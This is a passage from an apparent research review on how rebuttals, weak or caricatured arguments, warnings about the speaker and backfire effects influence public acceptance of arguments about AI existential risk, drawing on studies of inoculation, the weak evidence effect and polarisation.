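A larger experiment at Dartmouth College covered both climate change and genetically modified (GM) food. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues analysed responses from 3,007 Americans, with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Half read about how the tobacco industry had used fake experts to dispute the dangers of smoking, and how other people now use the same tactic on climate change and GM food. The other half read about Delta Airlines. Everyone then rated some headlines and chose which they would click on. Finally, they read a misleading petition, either against the scientific consensus on climate change or against the consensus that GM food is safe.

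The GM part is closer to AI risk than the climate part. Inoculation on climate protects people's acceptance of a danger, whereas inoculation on GM food protects their confidence in a technology from an alarming message. (The alarming message in this experiment was false. The same process could protect people from a true one.)

The GM petition made uninoculated people's beliefs less accurate by 0.115 points on a four-point scale, and inoculated people's by 0.064. For climate, the losses were 0.087 and 0.054. Chun and colleagues conclude that inoculation failed to neutralise the misinformation, and it certainly didn't neutralise all of it. But inoculated people lost about 40% less accuracy on both subjects, and even with 3,007 people the study was too small to reliably distinguish a reduction of that size from none.

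Inoculation had a clearer effect on what people chose to read. When participants picked one of four climate headlines, 73.4% of inoculated people chose one with a reliable expert, compared with 63.6% of the others. For GM food, the figures were 61.3% and 57.3%. Nearly all of the effect came from inoculated people avoiding headlines about fake experts, such as a farmer with opinions on GM food; they didn't become noticeably keener on the reliable headlines.

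Inoculated readers became slightly less keen on one headline, which reported that 90 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine considered GM food safe. Chun and colleagues suspect that these readers took the laureates for fake experts. The effect was tiny, about 0.07 points on a four-point scale, and with eight headlines and two questions about each, one odd result could be chance. Still, publicity about AI risk has relied heavily on famous names. Stephen Hawking was a physicist, and many of the people who signed the open letter of 2023 were entrepreneurs. A reader who has just learned to ask whether an eminent person knows the subject might well skip an article about that letter, even if the letter summarised an excellent argument by people who do know it.

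### Better judgement or more distrust

The Nobel headline illustrates a recurring dispute in misinformation research. If an inoculated person rates a false headline as less believable, she may have become better at telling true from false, or she may have become more suspicious of all headlines. Suppose she used to rate true headlines 5 out of 7 and false ones 3. If she now rates them 5 and 2, her judgement has improved. If she now rates them 4 and 2, she is more suspicious but no better at telling them apart. A study that shows people only false headlines can't distinguish these two results.

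Researchers use a method from signal detection theory to measure separately how well people tell true claims from false ones and how readily they believe claims of any kind. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation has improved people's ability to tell true from false headlines in some evaluations but not in others. It cites one reanalysis of inoculation games which found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

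Guo and colleagues tried to avoid this. They taught some of their 749 American participants persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. Some of these participants also read a reminder that a claim isn't false just because it uses such a strategy. Everyone then rated 20 claims on a seven-point scale. The false ones were AI-generated, and the true ones came from news outlets and official sources.

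Among people who got both the lesson and the reminder, the gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than among people who got no lesson, but the difference was not statistically significant. For claims about unfamiliar subjects, the gap was 0.42 points wider, a statistically significant difference. Average belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, so this lesson, at least, did not make people cynical.

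Learning to reject headlines about killer robots could make someone either more or less receptive to Carlsmith's paper on AI risk. If the rebuttal improved her judgement, she might give the paper more credit for not relying on killer robots. If it taught her that talk of human extinction is always alarmism, she will think less of the paper too. Guo and colleagues found appeals to fear in 30% of the false claims they collected, so readers have reason to be wary of such appeals, but an accurate warning about extinction would also frighten people. The experiment gives some hope that people can learn to notice fear without treating it as a sign of falsehood, although none of the participants had to judge a long argument.

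### Warnings about the speaker

A rebuttal can also attack the person making the argument instead of the argument itself. Psychologists study a milder version called forewarning, in which people learn in advance that someone intends to persuade them, or what position that person will argue for. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reports that earlier reviewers disagreed about the effects of such warnings. One had examined 12 studies and concluded that warnings make people more resistant to persuasion, while others thought the effects could vary widely depending on the details.

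Two 2026 papers report experiments with warnings about AI chatbots. AI is the speaker in these experiments, so they aren't direct evidence of what people think of AI risk, but they show how much a few sentences about a source can matter.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a short warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. Warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%, which was a modest difference of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

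*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) used a more hostile message. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of the message also included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

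Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued back more, at least judging by an AI model's comparison of the transcripts. DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that people might stop making an effort once they distrusted the chatbot. Those who saw the strongest message were also somewhat less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. In this report's terms, the message caused attenuation during the conversation and perhaps some avoidance afterwards.

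None of these warnings mentioned housing policy or tax cuts. Discrediting a source can therefore weaken an argument that nobody has refuted, whether the argument is sound or misleading. Listeners can still be reasonable to respond this way. Orchinik and Rand's warning was true, since the chatbot did have instructions to persuade, and someone who can't check every fact should care whether the speaker is choosing them selectively.

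It is less clear whether the distrust spreads to AI generally. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's, it did, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Both teams gave the warnings immediately before the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would last a week.

### Rebuttals in coverage of AI risk

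Some people dismiss AI existential risk as science fiction, and others as marketing hype or a distraction from the harm that AI is already doing. A news story could include any of these rebuttals, and a reader could remember it when she meets the full argument. But each rebuttal should affect her quite differently.

Calling AI risk "science fiction" comes closest to what McGuire studied, because it is a claim about the argument. But McGuire's refutations were about 600 words long and answered two counterarguments in detail. A scientist who says in one sentence that AI risk sounds like a film gives the reader little to use against Carlsmith's six premises. The reader learns that a clever person finds the idea silly, which may be enough to put her off, but these experiments measured a different process.

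A critical book review is a much better match for a refutational defence. Kraus's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, sets out the book's case and then explains where it is weak. Someone who read the review first would probably find the book less persuasive as a result, which would be reasonable if the review's objections are good.

Calling a warning "marketing hype" is an attack on the speaker, so the chatbot experiments are a better guide to its effects than McGuire's are. When Amodei asked the industry to slow down, some readers called it a marketing ploy. A reader who already believes that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful has a reason to discount anything Amodei writes about it. She has much less reason to discount Carlsmith, who could be right whatever Amodei's motives are, or MIRI, which wants governments to halt AI development.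 Arguments from the companies should therefore suffer most. Other arguments could suffer too if the reader can't tell the companies from their critics, or if she assumes that everyone who warns about AI is selling it.

Someone can accept every step of Carlsmith's argument and still call AI risk "a distraction" because they think politicians should deal first with the harm AI is doing now. A study that measured only how likely people thought an AI catastrophe was might find no effect from this rebuttal. An effect would be more likely to show up in what people want governments to do, or in whether they read Carlsmith's paper.

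News coverage is also likely to have weaker effects than laboratory inoculation because the experiments used people who already held the belief being protected. McGuire chose beliefs that students held almost unanimously, and Fransen and colleagues excluded students who weren't fairly sure of theirs. They also found that McGuire's beliefs are no longer truisms. In a pilot test with 56 students, these beliefs scored between 6.25 and 11.73 out of 15, whereas McGuire's students had averaged above 12. "AI will not wipe us out" may be a truism for some people, who have never considered the alternative, but many others are unsure. A story that explains the risk and quotes a sceptic introduces these people to a disagreement in which they could take either side, because they have no firm belief for it to protect.

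A full argument also includes answers to objections, which McGuire's attacks were not designed to provide. In his paper, Carlsmith can explain why the danger doesn't depend on robots or hatred, which answers the rebuttal the woman remembers from the article. Soares had the same opportunity when Kestin questioned him at Harvard, and the audience still left more worried than it arrived. A writer who knows which rebuttals people have heard can answer them early, though this is harder when the rebuttal is about her motives.

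The total effect of rebuttals also depends on how many readers of the full argument have heard one and remember it. Suppose one reader in five remembers a rebuttal, and it reduces the argument's effect on that reader by 37%, as the refutational defence did in the Dutch experiment. The argument would then lose about 7% of its effect across all readers. In the first section's example, where the argument added 15 points of concern, that would be about one point. If four readers in five remembered a rebuttal, the loss would be more than four points.

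Counting the rebuttals in news articles would help narrow this down, but only if the count separated one-line dismissals from proper refutations and attacks on motives. It would also have to cover more than the news, because the woman may have forgotten every article she has read about AI and still remember what her colleague says at lunch.

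## Prior exposure to a weak or distorted argument alone

Many stories about AI risk contain no rebuttal. The woman in the first section's example read that Musk and Hawking were worried about killer robots, and nobody in the article disagreed. McGuire's method always included a refutation, so his experiments don't show how such an article would affect her. Yet most people who talk about idea inoculation mean exposure to a weak argument without a rebuttal. Alexander's definition of the effect in *The Cowpox of Doubt* mentions only weak arguments, although the Christian in his example refutes one himself.

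In some experiments, people who heard a weak argument ended up less convinced of its conclusion than people who heard no argument.

### Weak evidence that lowers belief

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists at Brown University, called this the weak evidence effect. In one example from the university's account of the research (Brown University, 2011), they asked participants how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some participants first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit. They thought this outcome less likely than did participants who had not read about the credit, even though a separate group judged the credit to be evidence for the outcome.

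The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Scharfenberg's *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (2011) describes an experiment run on 98 Americans about a month before the 2010 congressional elections. Some read that a newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close race, while others read only that elections were coming. Participants could take $10 for certain, or $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives. Gambling had the higher average payout for anyone who gave the Republicans more than a one-in-three chance. People who had read about the endorsement were less likely to gamble, though gambling would have paid more, since the Republicans won. But if half of the 98 people were in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more, so it provides little information about the size of the effect.

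Fernbach and his colleagues think people concentrate on the cause they have just read about and forget the others. Someone thinking about electric cars might otherwise consider petrol prices or better batteries. After reading about the $250 tax credit, she considers only whether it would change anyone's mind, and decides it wouldn't. Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that participants had to decide quickly, as people do when shopping. He speculated that weak evidence probably influences long-term decisions too.

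On this explanation, the killer-robot headline could make the woman less worried by getting her to consider only whether robots will rise up. The effect should be easy to reverse, because Carlsmith's paper describes the other ways AI could go wrong that she forgot. It should also be smaller for people who had no better reasons to worry in the first place. Most people can think of several reasons to buy an electric car, but someone who had never considered how AI might go wrong would have few reasons for the headline to displace.

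### What people infer from missing evidence

Another possible explanation is that when someone trying to convince you offers only weak evidence, you infer that they have nothing stronger. LessWrong readers suggested this when they discussed the Brown research under the title *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*. One added that a tax credit of only $250 suggests that Congress doesn't care much about electric cars. But according to the paper's abstract, quoted on the same page, the second of its five experiments ruled out an inference from missing evidence. The weak evidence effect can therefore occur without that inference, though other experiments suggest that the inference can also lower belief.

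Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, asked 95 students at Cardiff University whether a fictional applicant, James, should get a place to study mathematics. The students rated him from 0 to 100 based on his exam grades, then again after reading a reference. One group read a reference from the teacher who had taught James maths throughout his last two years at school, which said that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart. Their ratings went down. Another group read the same words from a tutor who met James once a term, and their ratings did not reliably change. A maths teacher would know whether James was good at maths and would presumably mention it if he was, but the tutor might not know.

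A third group read the teacher's glowing account of James's mathematical ability before the remark about punctuality, and this time the remark raised their ratings. That fits the explanation, since these students had no missing praise to wonder about. When Harris and colleagues asked participants why they had changed their minds, some said that the teacher had left out a lot of information about James's ability. The comparison between the teacher and the tutor is less secure, because it is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that the teacher's remark would lower ratings more than the tutor's. The same team developed the account further in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013).

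Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the inference with a game, so that everyone could see how strong the evidence was. A judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more than 5 inches. One contestant can see all the sticks, wants the judge to say "longer", and may reveal one stick. If she reveals a 6-inch stick, that alone is slight evidence that the average is above 5 inches. But if it is her longest stick, the other four are each between 1 and 6 inches, and if those four average 3.5 inches, all five average only 4.

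The 723 participants first said which stick from an example set they expected a contestant to reveal. About two-thirds expected contestants to reveal their strongest evidence. Participants then acted as the judge, rating their belief from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning undecided. When the evidence was weak, those who had expected the strongest evidence gave an average rating of 34.7, so the weak evidence had moved them towards the opposite conclusion. The others averaged 50.1, so the evidence had hardly moved them.

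Barnett and colleagues did not randomly assign people's expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game. The researchers also told all participants exactly what each contestant wanted. Still, the result suggests that whether a weak argument backfires can depend on what the reader thinks the speaker was trying to do.

### A worked example

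Suppose the woman initially gives a 30% chance that advanced AI is a serious danger, or odds of 30 to 70. To update her odds, she multiplies the 30 by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely she would be to encounter the evidence if the danger were real than if it weren't.

She then hears an advocate make a weak argument about killer robots, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. She also notices that the advocate offers nothing better. She thinks the chance of this would be 26% if the danger were real and 60% if it weren't, a ratio of about 0.43. Later she reads a strong argument with a ratio of 4.

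| | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before hearing anything | 30 to 70 | 30% |
| Counting only the weak argument (× 1.2) | 36 to 70 | 34% |
| Also counting the lack of a better one (× 0.43) | 15.5 to 70 | 18% |
| After the strong argument, which cancels the 0.43 (36 × 4) | 144 to 70 | 67% |

The advocate's argument backfires because what the woman infers from the silence outweighs the argument's slight support. An argument of this strength backfires only if the silence ratio is below about 0.83 (1 divided by 1.2).

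The strong argument cancels the inference because the woman had lowered her estimate of the danger only because she thought there was no better argument, and now she has read one. If she had read only the strong argument, she would have reached 63% (120 to 70). Having heard the weak one as well, she reaches 67%, so the publicity helped slightly in the end. It also made the strong argument move her further, by 49 points instead of 33, whereas attenuation would have made it move her less.

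This requires her to remember why she became sceptical. If she remembers only that people who worry about AI have no good arguments, she may keep the 0.43 when she reads the strong argument. Her odds would then be about 62 to 70, or a probability of 47%, a net loss of 16 points. The experiment at Cardiff doesn't show which is more likely, because nobody in it read the weak reference before the strong one.

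She may also never read the strong argument, because someone who has concluded that there are no better arguments has little reason to open a long paper that claims to contain one. If 10 people in 100 would normally read it, and hearing the weak argument reduces this to 5, the average belief across all 100 would fall from about 33% to about 21%. Most of that fall comes from people who would not have read the paper anyway. Even if 10 people still read it, the average would be only 23%, because the other 90 would have heard a bad argument and never learned that there was a better one. On this account, the lasting damage is among people who never read the full argument, whether they avoid it or don't come across it.

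### Who chose the argument

The inference makes sense only if the person making the weak argument would have known of any better ones and wanted to use them. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) tested whether people take this into account by asking 325 British participants to imagine a politician who ignores a question about whether the government's tax reforms have made the country richer. Participants took the silence as a sign that the reforms had failed. They drew a stronger conclusion when the politician was the finance minister than when he was a junior member of parliament from outside the finance department. Their conclusion was also stronger when he ignored the question in parliament, where lying was illegal, than when he ignored a journalist in the street.

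A journalist who writes about AI is often more like the junior politician. She may never have read Carlsmith, and because her job is to attract readers, she may choose the most striking claim over the best-supported one. A reader who understands this shouldn't infer much from what a headline omits. If the reader gives the omission a ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.43, her belief rises from 30% to 32%, so the headline hasn't made her more skeptical.

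But many readers don't know who chose the argument. The CBS headline named Musk and Hawking, and someone might reasonably assume that two famous men who wanted to warn the public had given their best reasons. A commenter on *The Cowpox of Doubt* used similar reasoning about homeopathy. He had not looked up how many doctors believed in it, but assumed that if a substantial number did, homeopaths would mention this whenever anyone questioned them. This shortcut is sensible, but it works only if the missing evidence would have reached you. Most people who know of the Terminator have not heard of Carlsmith's paper, even though it has existed since 2021.

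When an advocate chooses her own words, her audience has more reason to assume that she chose the strongest argument available. A weak answer in a television interview could therefore do more harm than an equally weak paraphrase by a reporter, even though advocates usually want to control their message so that journalists can't distort it. An advocate can reduce the harm by saying that she has time for only part of the case and telling people where to find the rest. MIRI's plan to use interviews and social media to lead people to a book should help, provided that people can tell the interview isn't the whole argument.

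The words used to describe evidence may also matter. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, studied how undergraduates and online participants understood expert reports in criminal cases. *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, a National Association of Science Writers account of Martire's work, gives an example of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Mock jurors who saw the number thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, but when they instead saw the standard verbal translation, "weak or limited" evidence, they thought him less likely to be guilty.

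A ratio of 4.5 is slightly higher than that of the strong argument in the worked example, and it should move someone from 30% to 66%. The jurors may have thought that by "weak or limited" the expert meant the evidence was no good. Advocates who describe their case modestly run a similar risk. "There is some limited evidence that AI could be dangerous" may accurately summarize what a researcher believes, but a listener could hear it as an admission that there is nothing to worry about.

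### Mistaking the full argument for the caricature

The example so far assumes that the woman recognises Carlsmith's paper as a different argument from the one in the headline. If she instead reads about AI systems seeking power and pictures an army of robots, she will think she has already considered the argument, and her belief will stay at 18%.

Even a small number of such readers could reverse the result of the worked example. Among people who heard the weak argument first, those who recognise the paper as new reach 67%, and those who mistake it for the caricature stay at 18%. Among people who heard only the strong argument, belief reaches 63%. If more than about one reader in twelve makes the mistake, the first group's average is lower, and there is a net loss. (Some people would misread the paper even if they had never seen the headline, so only the additional mistakes should count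 against it.)

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that films such as The Terminator and The Matrix have already given people a way to imagine losing control of AI, but have also left them with the impression that it belongs with superhero villains and not with serious policy. This is plausible, but they did not test it. An experiment could do so fairly cheaply by showing some people a killer-robot headline, then asking everyone to read Carlsmith's argument and summarise it. If those who had seen the headline mentioned robots or hatred of humans much more often, the caricature would be affecting how they read the argument.

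A bad first argument could also do lasting damage if people average the arguments they hear instead of adding them up. Suppose someone would rate a case at 80 out of 100 after hearing only a strong argument, and at 50 after hearing only a weak one. If they average the two, hearing both will leave them at 65, so the weak argument lowers their rating even though it adds evidence. Harris and colleagues report that people often average evidence in traditional laboratory tasks, but the students in their own study didn't. Those students gave James an average rating of 77.5 after the teacher's glowing account of his ability, and the remark about his punctuality raised it further.

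That is encouraging for people who seek publicity, although the order was the reverse of the one that worries them. A caricature does the most damage if people form an impression early and fit later information to it, which psychologists call a primacy effect. McGuire found that order made almost no difference, but his students already understood the beliefs. Someone who first meets an unfamiliar idea in a film at age twelve may have years to get used to that version before she reads another.

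### The feeling of already knowing

People could also avoid the full argument because they think they already know it. The LessWrong commenter suspected this of students who had encountered a small version of an idea. For example, someone might decline to read a paper on AI risk because she has seen films about it and assumes the paper makes the same argument.

Many people say they understand how an everyday object such as a zip works, then discover that they don't when asked to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. AI risk seems likely to produce this illusion, because "the machines turn against us" is easy to remember and sounds like an explanation. Someone who tried to explain why the machines would do this, and why nobody would stop them, might soon notice that they were missing most of Carlsmith's premises.

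In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who had to explain in detail how a political policy would work became less confident that they understood it and less extreme in their views. They were also less likely to donate to organisations on their own side than people who had only given reasons for their position.

Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated these experiments with 306, 405 and 343 participants. They had committed to their methods in advance, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. As their title puts it, *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. (This was separate from Fernbach's research on weak evidence, so it isn't a failed replication of the weak evidence effect.)

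Given this failure, asking a sceptic about AI risk to explain what she is rejecting can't be relied on to change her mind. The experiments didn't test whether people who feel they already understand a subject read less about it, because participants weren't choosing what to read. The feeling might lead some people to read more, since a little knowledge can make a subject more interesting, and someone who has never heard of AI risk has no reason to look for a paper about it. To find out, researchers could show some people a headline about AI risk, ask everyone how well they understand the subject, and then count how many in each group open a longer article.

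### Repetition, forgotten sources and films

Publicity can also make people easier to persuade. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, even without being given a reason to believe it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A person who has seen ten headlines saying that AI could wipe out humanity may find the idea less outlandish when she reads it in a serious paper. This could help considerably if many people reject the conclusion because it sounds absurd.

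Repetition can also make the false parts of a message more believable. Someone who keeps reading that robots will hate us may come to believe it, which could confuse her when she reads Carlsmith. If she hears "AI risk is just science fiction" as often as she hears the warnings, repetition makes both more believable.

A message from an unreliable source can also become more persuasive over time, because people remember what it claimed but forget why they distrusted it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. It doesn't appear in every experiment, and is most likely when people learn that the source is unreliable after they have taken in the message.

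In the worked example, the woman fell to 18% because she noticed that the advocate had nothing better to offer. If she later forgets the advocate and remembers only the argument, the ratio of 0.43 no longer applies, and the remaining ratio of 1.2 puts her at 34%, slightly above where she began. But she could just as easily forget the argument and remember that the advocate was unconvincing. Which she forgets first could determine whether the publicity helps or harms, and it may depend on how memorable the argument was. Arguments about killer robots are very memorable, so she may be more likely to forget the advocate first.

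Films are an extreme case, because nobody expects a film director to have chosen the strongest evidence for AI risk. The lack of a good argument in The Terminator therefore gives the audience no reason to think there isn't one. A film may also make a disaster seem more likely simply by making it easier to imagine. Trippenbach and colleagues use the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, to explain why real stories of harm from chatbots affect people strongly. A vivid film about an AI takeover might have a similar effect, unless its audience sets it aside because it is fiction.

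Fiction has sometimes made people take a danger seriously. The Day After, a 1983 television film, showed the effects of a nuclear war on the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing research on the film, count it among those that made an issue more prominent and mobilised the public. They think it succeeded because its audience had already seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many older viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. People who watch films about AI takeover have no comparable memories.

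Viewers of The Day After also already believed that nuclear weapons existed and could destroy a city, so the film could succeed by making them think about that danger. A film about AI has to convince people that the danger is real as well. It could get people talking more about AI without making them any more convinced, and a survey that asked only how important they thought the issue was would miss the difference. Trippenbach and colleagues also mention recent evidence that the television series Black Mirror has influenced how people discuss technology. That makes it more likely that fiction affects what people picture when they hear about AI risk, but someone who pictures a killer robot can still follow an argument that doesn't involve one.

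## Backfire and polarisation in communication about technology risk

The woman in the earlier examples had no political views, so if the killer-robot headline put her off, it was because the argument was weak or somebody had rebutted it. But a warning about AI usually comes with a demand, such as regulating companies or halting their research, and some people will dislike the demand whatever they think of the argument. For years, many researchers and journalists believed that giving such people unwelcome facts would move their views in the opposite direction. If that were true of AI, even a faultless version of Carlsmith's argument could make some readers less worried.

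### How the backfire effect came and went

Much of this belief came from an experiment with 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest, reported in *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). The students read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by saying that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. For some students, the story also mentioned an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons but had hidden or destroyed them just before US forces arrived.

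Among conservatives, 32% agreed after reading the story without the correction, and 64% after reading it with the correction. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people mentally argue against unwelcome facts, and that some do so vigorously that they end up with more reasons for their old view.

But only 33 of the students were conservatives. If half of them read the correction, about five people account for the whole difference, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to more than 60 percentage points.

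The next round, with 197 students, had mixed results. Among conservatives, 67% of those who read a correction about Bush's tax cuts believed that the cuts had increased government revenue, compared with 36% of those who didn't read it. A correction about stem cell research worked on conservatives and centrists but had no reliable effect on liberals, whom Nyhan and Reifler had expected to resist it. When they repeated the Iraq experiment with a simpler story and question, the correction made conservatives *less* likely to believe in the weapons. The researchers wondered whether conservatives had come to care less about the war, or had followed the Bush administration as it moved away from weapons as the reason for the invasion.

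Corrections backfired in two of five experiments. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) complains that people nonetheless took the research to show that all corrections are counterproductive. He now thinks backfire is extremely rare.

Much larger experiments had found little backfire by then. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. The issues were polarised ones on which backfire seemed most likely, but none of the corrections backfired. An earlier draft, reported on by Poynter (2016), covered 36 issues and found backfire on one, again Iraq's weapons.

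Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, showed people evidence and arguments for or against a policy, which is closer to the question about AI than correcting a politician's mistake. Their first experiment, on gun control, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Evidence that gun control works barely changed anyone's views. Evidence that it doesn't work reduced support for stricter laws by about 8 percentage points among people who had supported them, whereas a backfire effect would have strengthened their support.

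In the second experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Compared with watching one video from each side, watching two in favour of an increase raised the hourly wage that people wanted by about $0.60 among opponents of an increase and $1.40 among supporters. Watching two videos against it lowered the figure by about $0.70 and $1.70. In a third experiment, 686 people read reports about whether the death penalty deters crime. (The paper's *Errata* corrects the number of participants in the last two experiments to these figures and leaves the conclusions unchanged.)

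Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the same direction as the evidence, and 11 of them were statistically significant. Some people could still have moved away from the evidence, because these estimates are averages. If 60 people in 100 move 10 points towards a conclusion and 40 move 5 points away from it, the average still rises by 4 points. Guess and Coppock acknowledge this problem, so they looked separately at the people thought most likely to backfire, such as strong partisans and those who cared most about the issue, and found no backfire among them either.

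### Backfire from unreliable questions

Some reported backfires may come from how researchers measure belief. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) reviewed the research in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* and found backfire in 37% of single-question measures, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions. Answers to a single question are often unreliable, meaning the same person may give a different answer a few weeks later without having learned anything.

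Suppose that people rate their belief in a false claim at 5 out of 10 on average, and consider those who rate it at 1. Some of them gave such a low answer partly by chance, perhaps because they misread the question. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is only 0.4, this group will average 3.4 the second time, even without a correction. If a correction lowers their belief by one point, they will average 2.4, so their belief will appear to have risen by 1.4 points even though the correction worked. With a correlation of 0.85, they would average 1.6 without the correction and 0.6 with it, and there would be no apparent backfire.

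This process, called regression to the mean, can't explain the original Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler asked each student only once and compared separate groups. Chance is a more likely explanation. A researcher who checks ten unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% significance level has about a 22% chance of finding at least one backfire, even if the message affects nobody. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that researchers have reported backfire in very different subgroups, including people worried about the side effects of vaccines, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and well-informed supporters of Sarah Palin.

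*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) tested the measurement explanation in two further experiments, in which 388 people and then another 532 rated 21 false claims. Some claims were political and others were trivial, such as the claim that Marmite, a British spread, is mainly meat. Some participants saw corrections, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. None of the claims backfired more among people who saw corrections than among people who didn't. The less consistently people rated a claim, the more often it seemed to backfire, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between reliability and backfire. How important people thought a claim was, and how strongly they had believed it, made no detectable difference.

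The survey at the Harvard book talk calls for the same caution, because the apparent backfire among experts there came from just two people.

### What remains

Few researchers now claim that backfire never happens. Cook and BaerbelW (2020) say in *The Debunking Handbook 2020* that it happens only occasionally, and advise people not to let fear of it stop them from correcting misinformation.

People may accept a fact but move away from the action it seems to recommend. In two studies of vaccination, correcting a myth made some of the most sceptical participants say they were less likely to vaccinate, even though participants accepted the corrections. According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, a later experiment using the second study's method found no backfire, so this result is shaky too. It is still a reason to measure beliefs and intentions separately, because someone could finish Carlsmith's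 paper more convinced that AI systems might seek power but less willing to support a halt to AI research.

False beliefs can last for years even if facts usually persuade people. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan offers several explanations that don't involve backfire. The effects of corrections fade, and people keep hearing the false claim from politicians they support. For example, after Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had fallen back to its earlier level.

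Corrections also rarely reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Similarly, very few people who see a killer-robot headline may ever come across a full argument about AI risk, in which case most will keep whatever opinion the headline gave them.

### Polarisation without backfire

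Polarisation means that groups draw apart. This can happen after everyone receives the same information, and even when nobody moves in the wrong direction. Suppose two groups, A and B, both rate their concern about AI at 30 out of 100 and then read the same warning. These are some invented results:

| | Group A | Group B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
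| Both groups respond equally | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Group B responds less | 42 | 32 | 37 | 10 |
| The warning backfires in group B | 46 | 26 | 36 | 20 |

The average is almost the same in all three outcomes, so a poll that reported only the average couldn't distinguish them. In the third row, the warning persuades both groups but opens a gap of 10 points between them. That would please an advocate who only wants more people to worry, but it might not please one who needs both groups to support a law, especially if politicians start to treat the issue as belonging to group A.

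The best-known experiment on polarisation over a new technology is about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the atomic and molecular scale. Polls had found that most Americans knew little or nothing about nanotechnology, and that those who knew most viewed it most favourably. Some researchers concluded that people would view it more favourably as they learned more. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) suspected instead that people who already liked technology were the first to read about it.

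Researchers asked 1,862 Americans whether the risks of nanotechnology outweighed its benefits. Before answering, about 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and another on possible risks, such as invisible devices that could spy on people and harm from breathing in tiny particles.

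Kahan and colleagues also measured participants' values on two scales, from individualist to communitarian and from hierarchical to egalitarian. According to their theory, called cultural cognition, people find it easier to believe that an activity is dangerous if they already disapprove of it. Individualists tend to dismiss the dangers of technology because accepting them would justify restrictions on markets. Egalitarians tend to accept these dangers because they already resent industry for creating inequality.

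The two paragraphs divided people along these lines, with hierarchical individualists leaning towards the benefits and egalitarian communitarians towards the risks. The published version, *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), reports the same conclusion. Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that the earlier polls had confused cause with effect.

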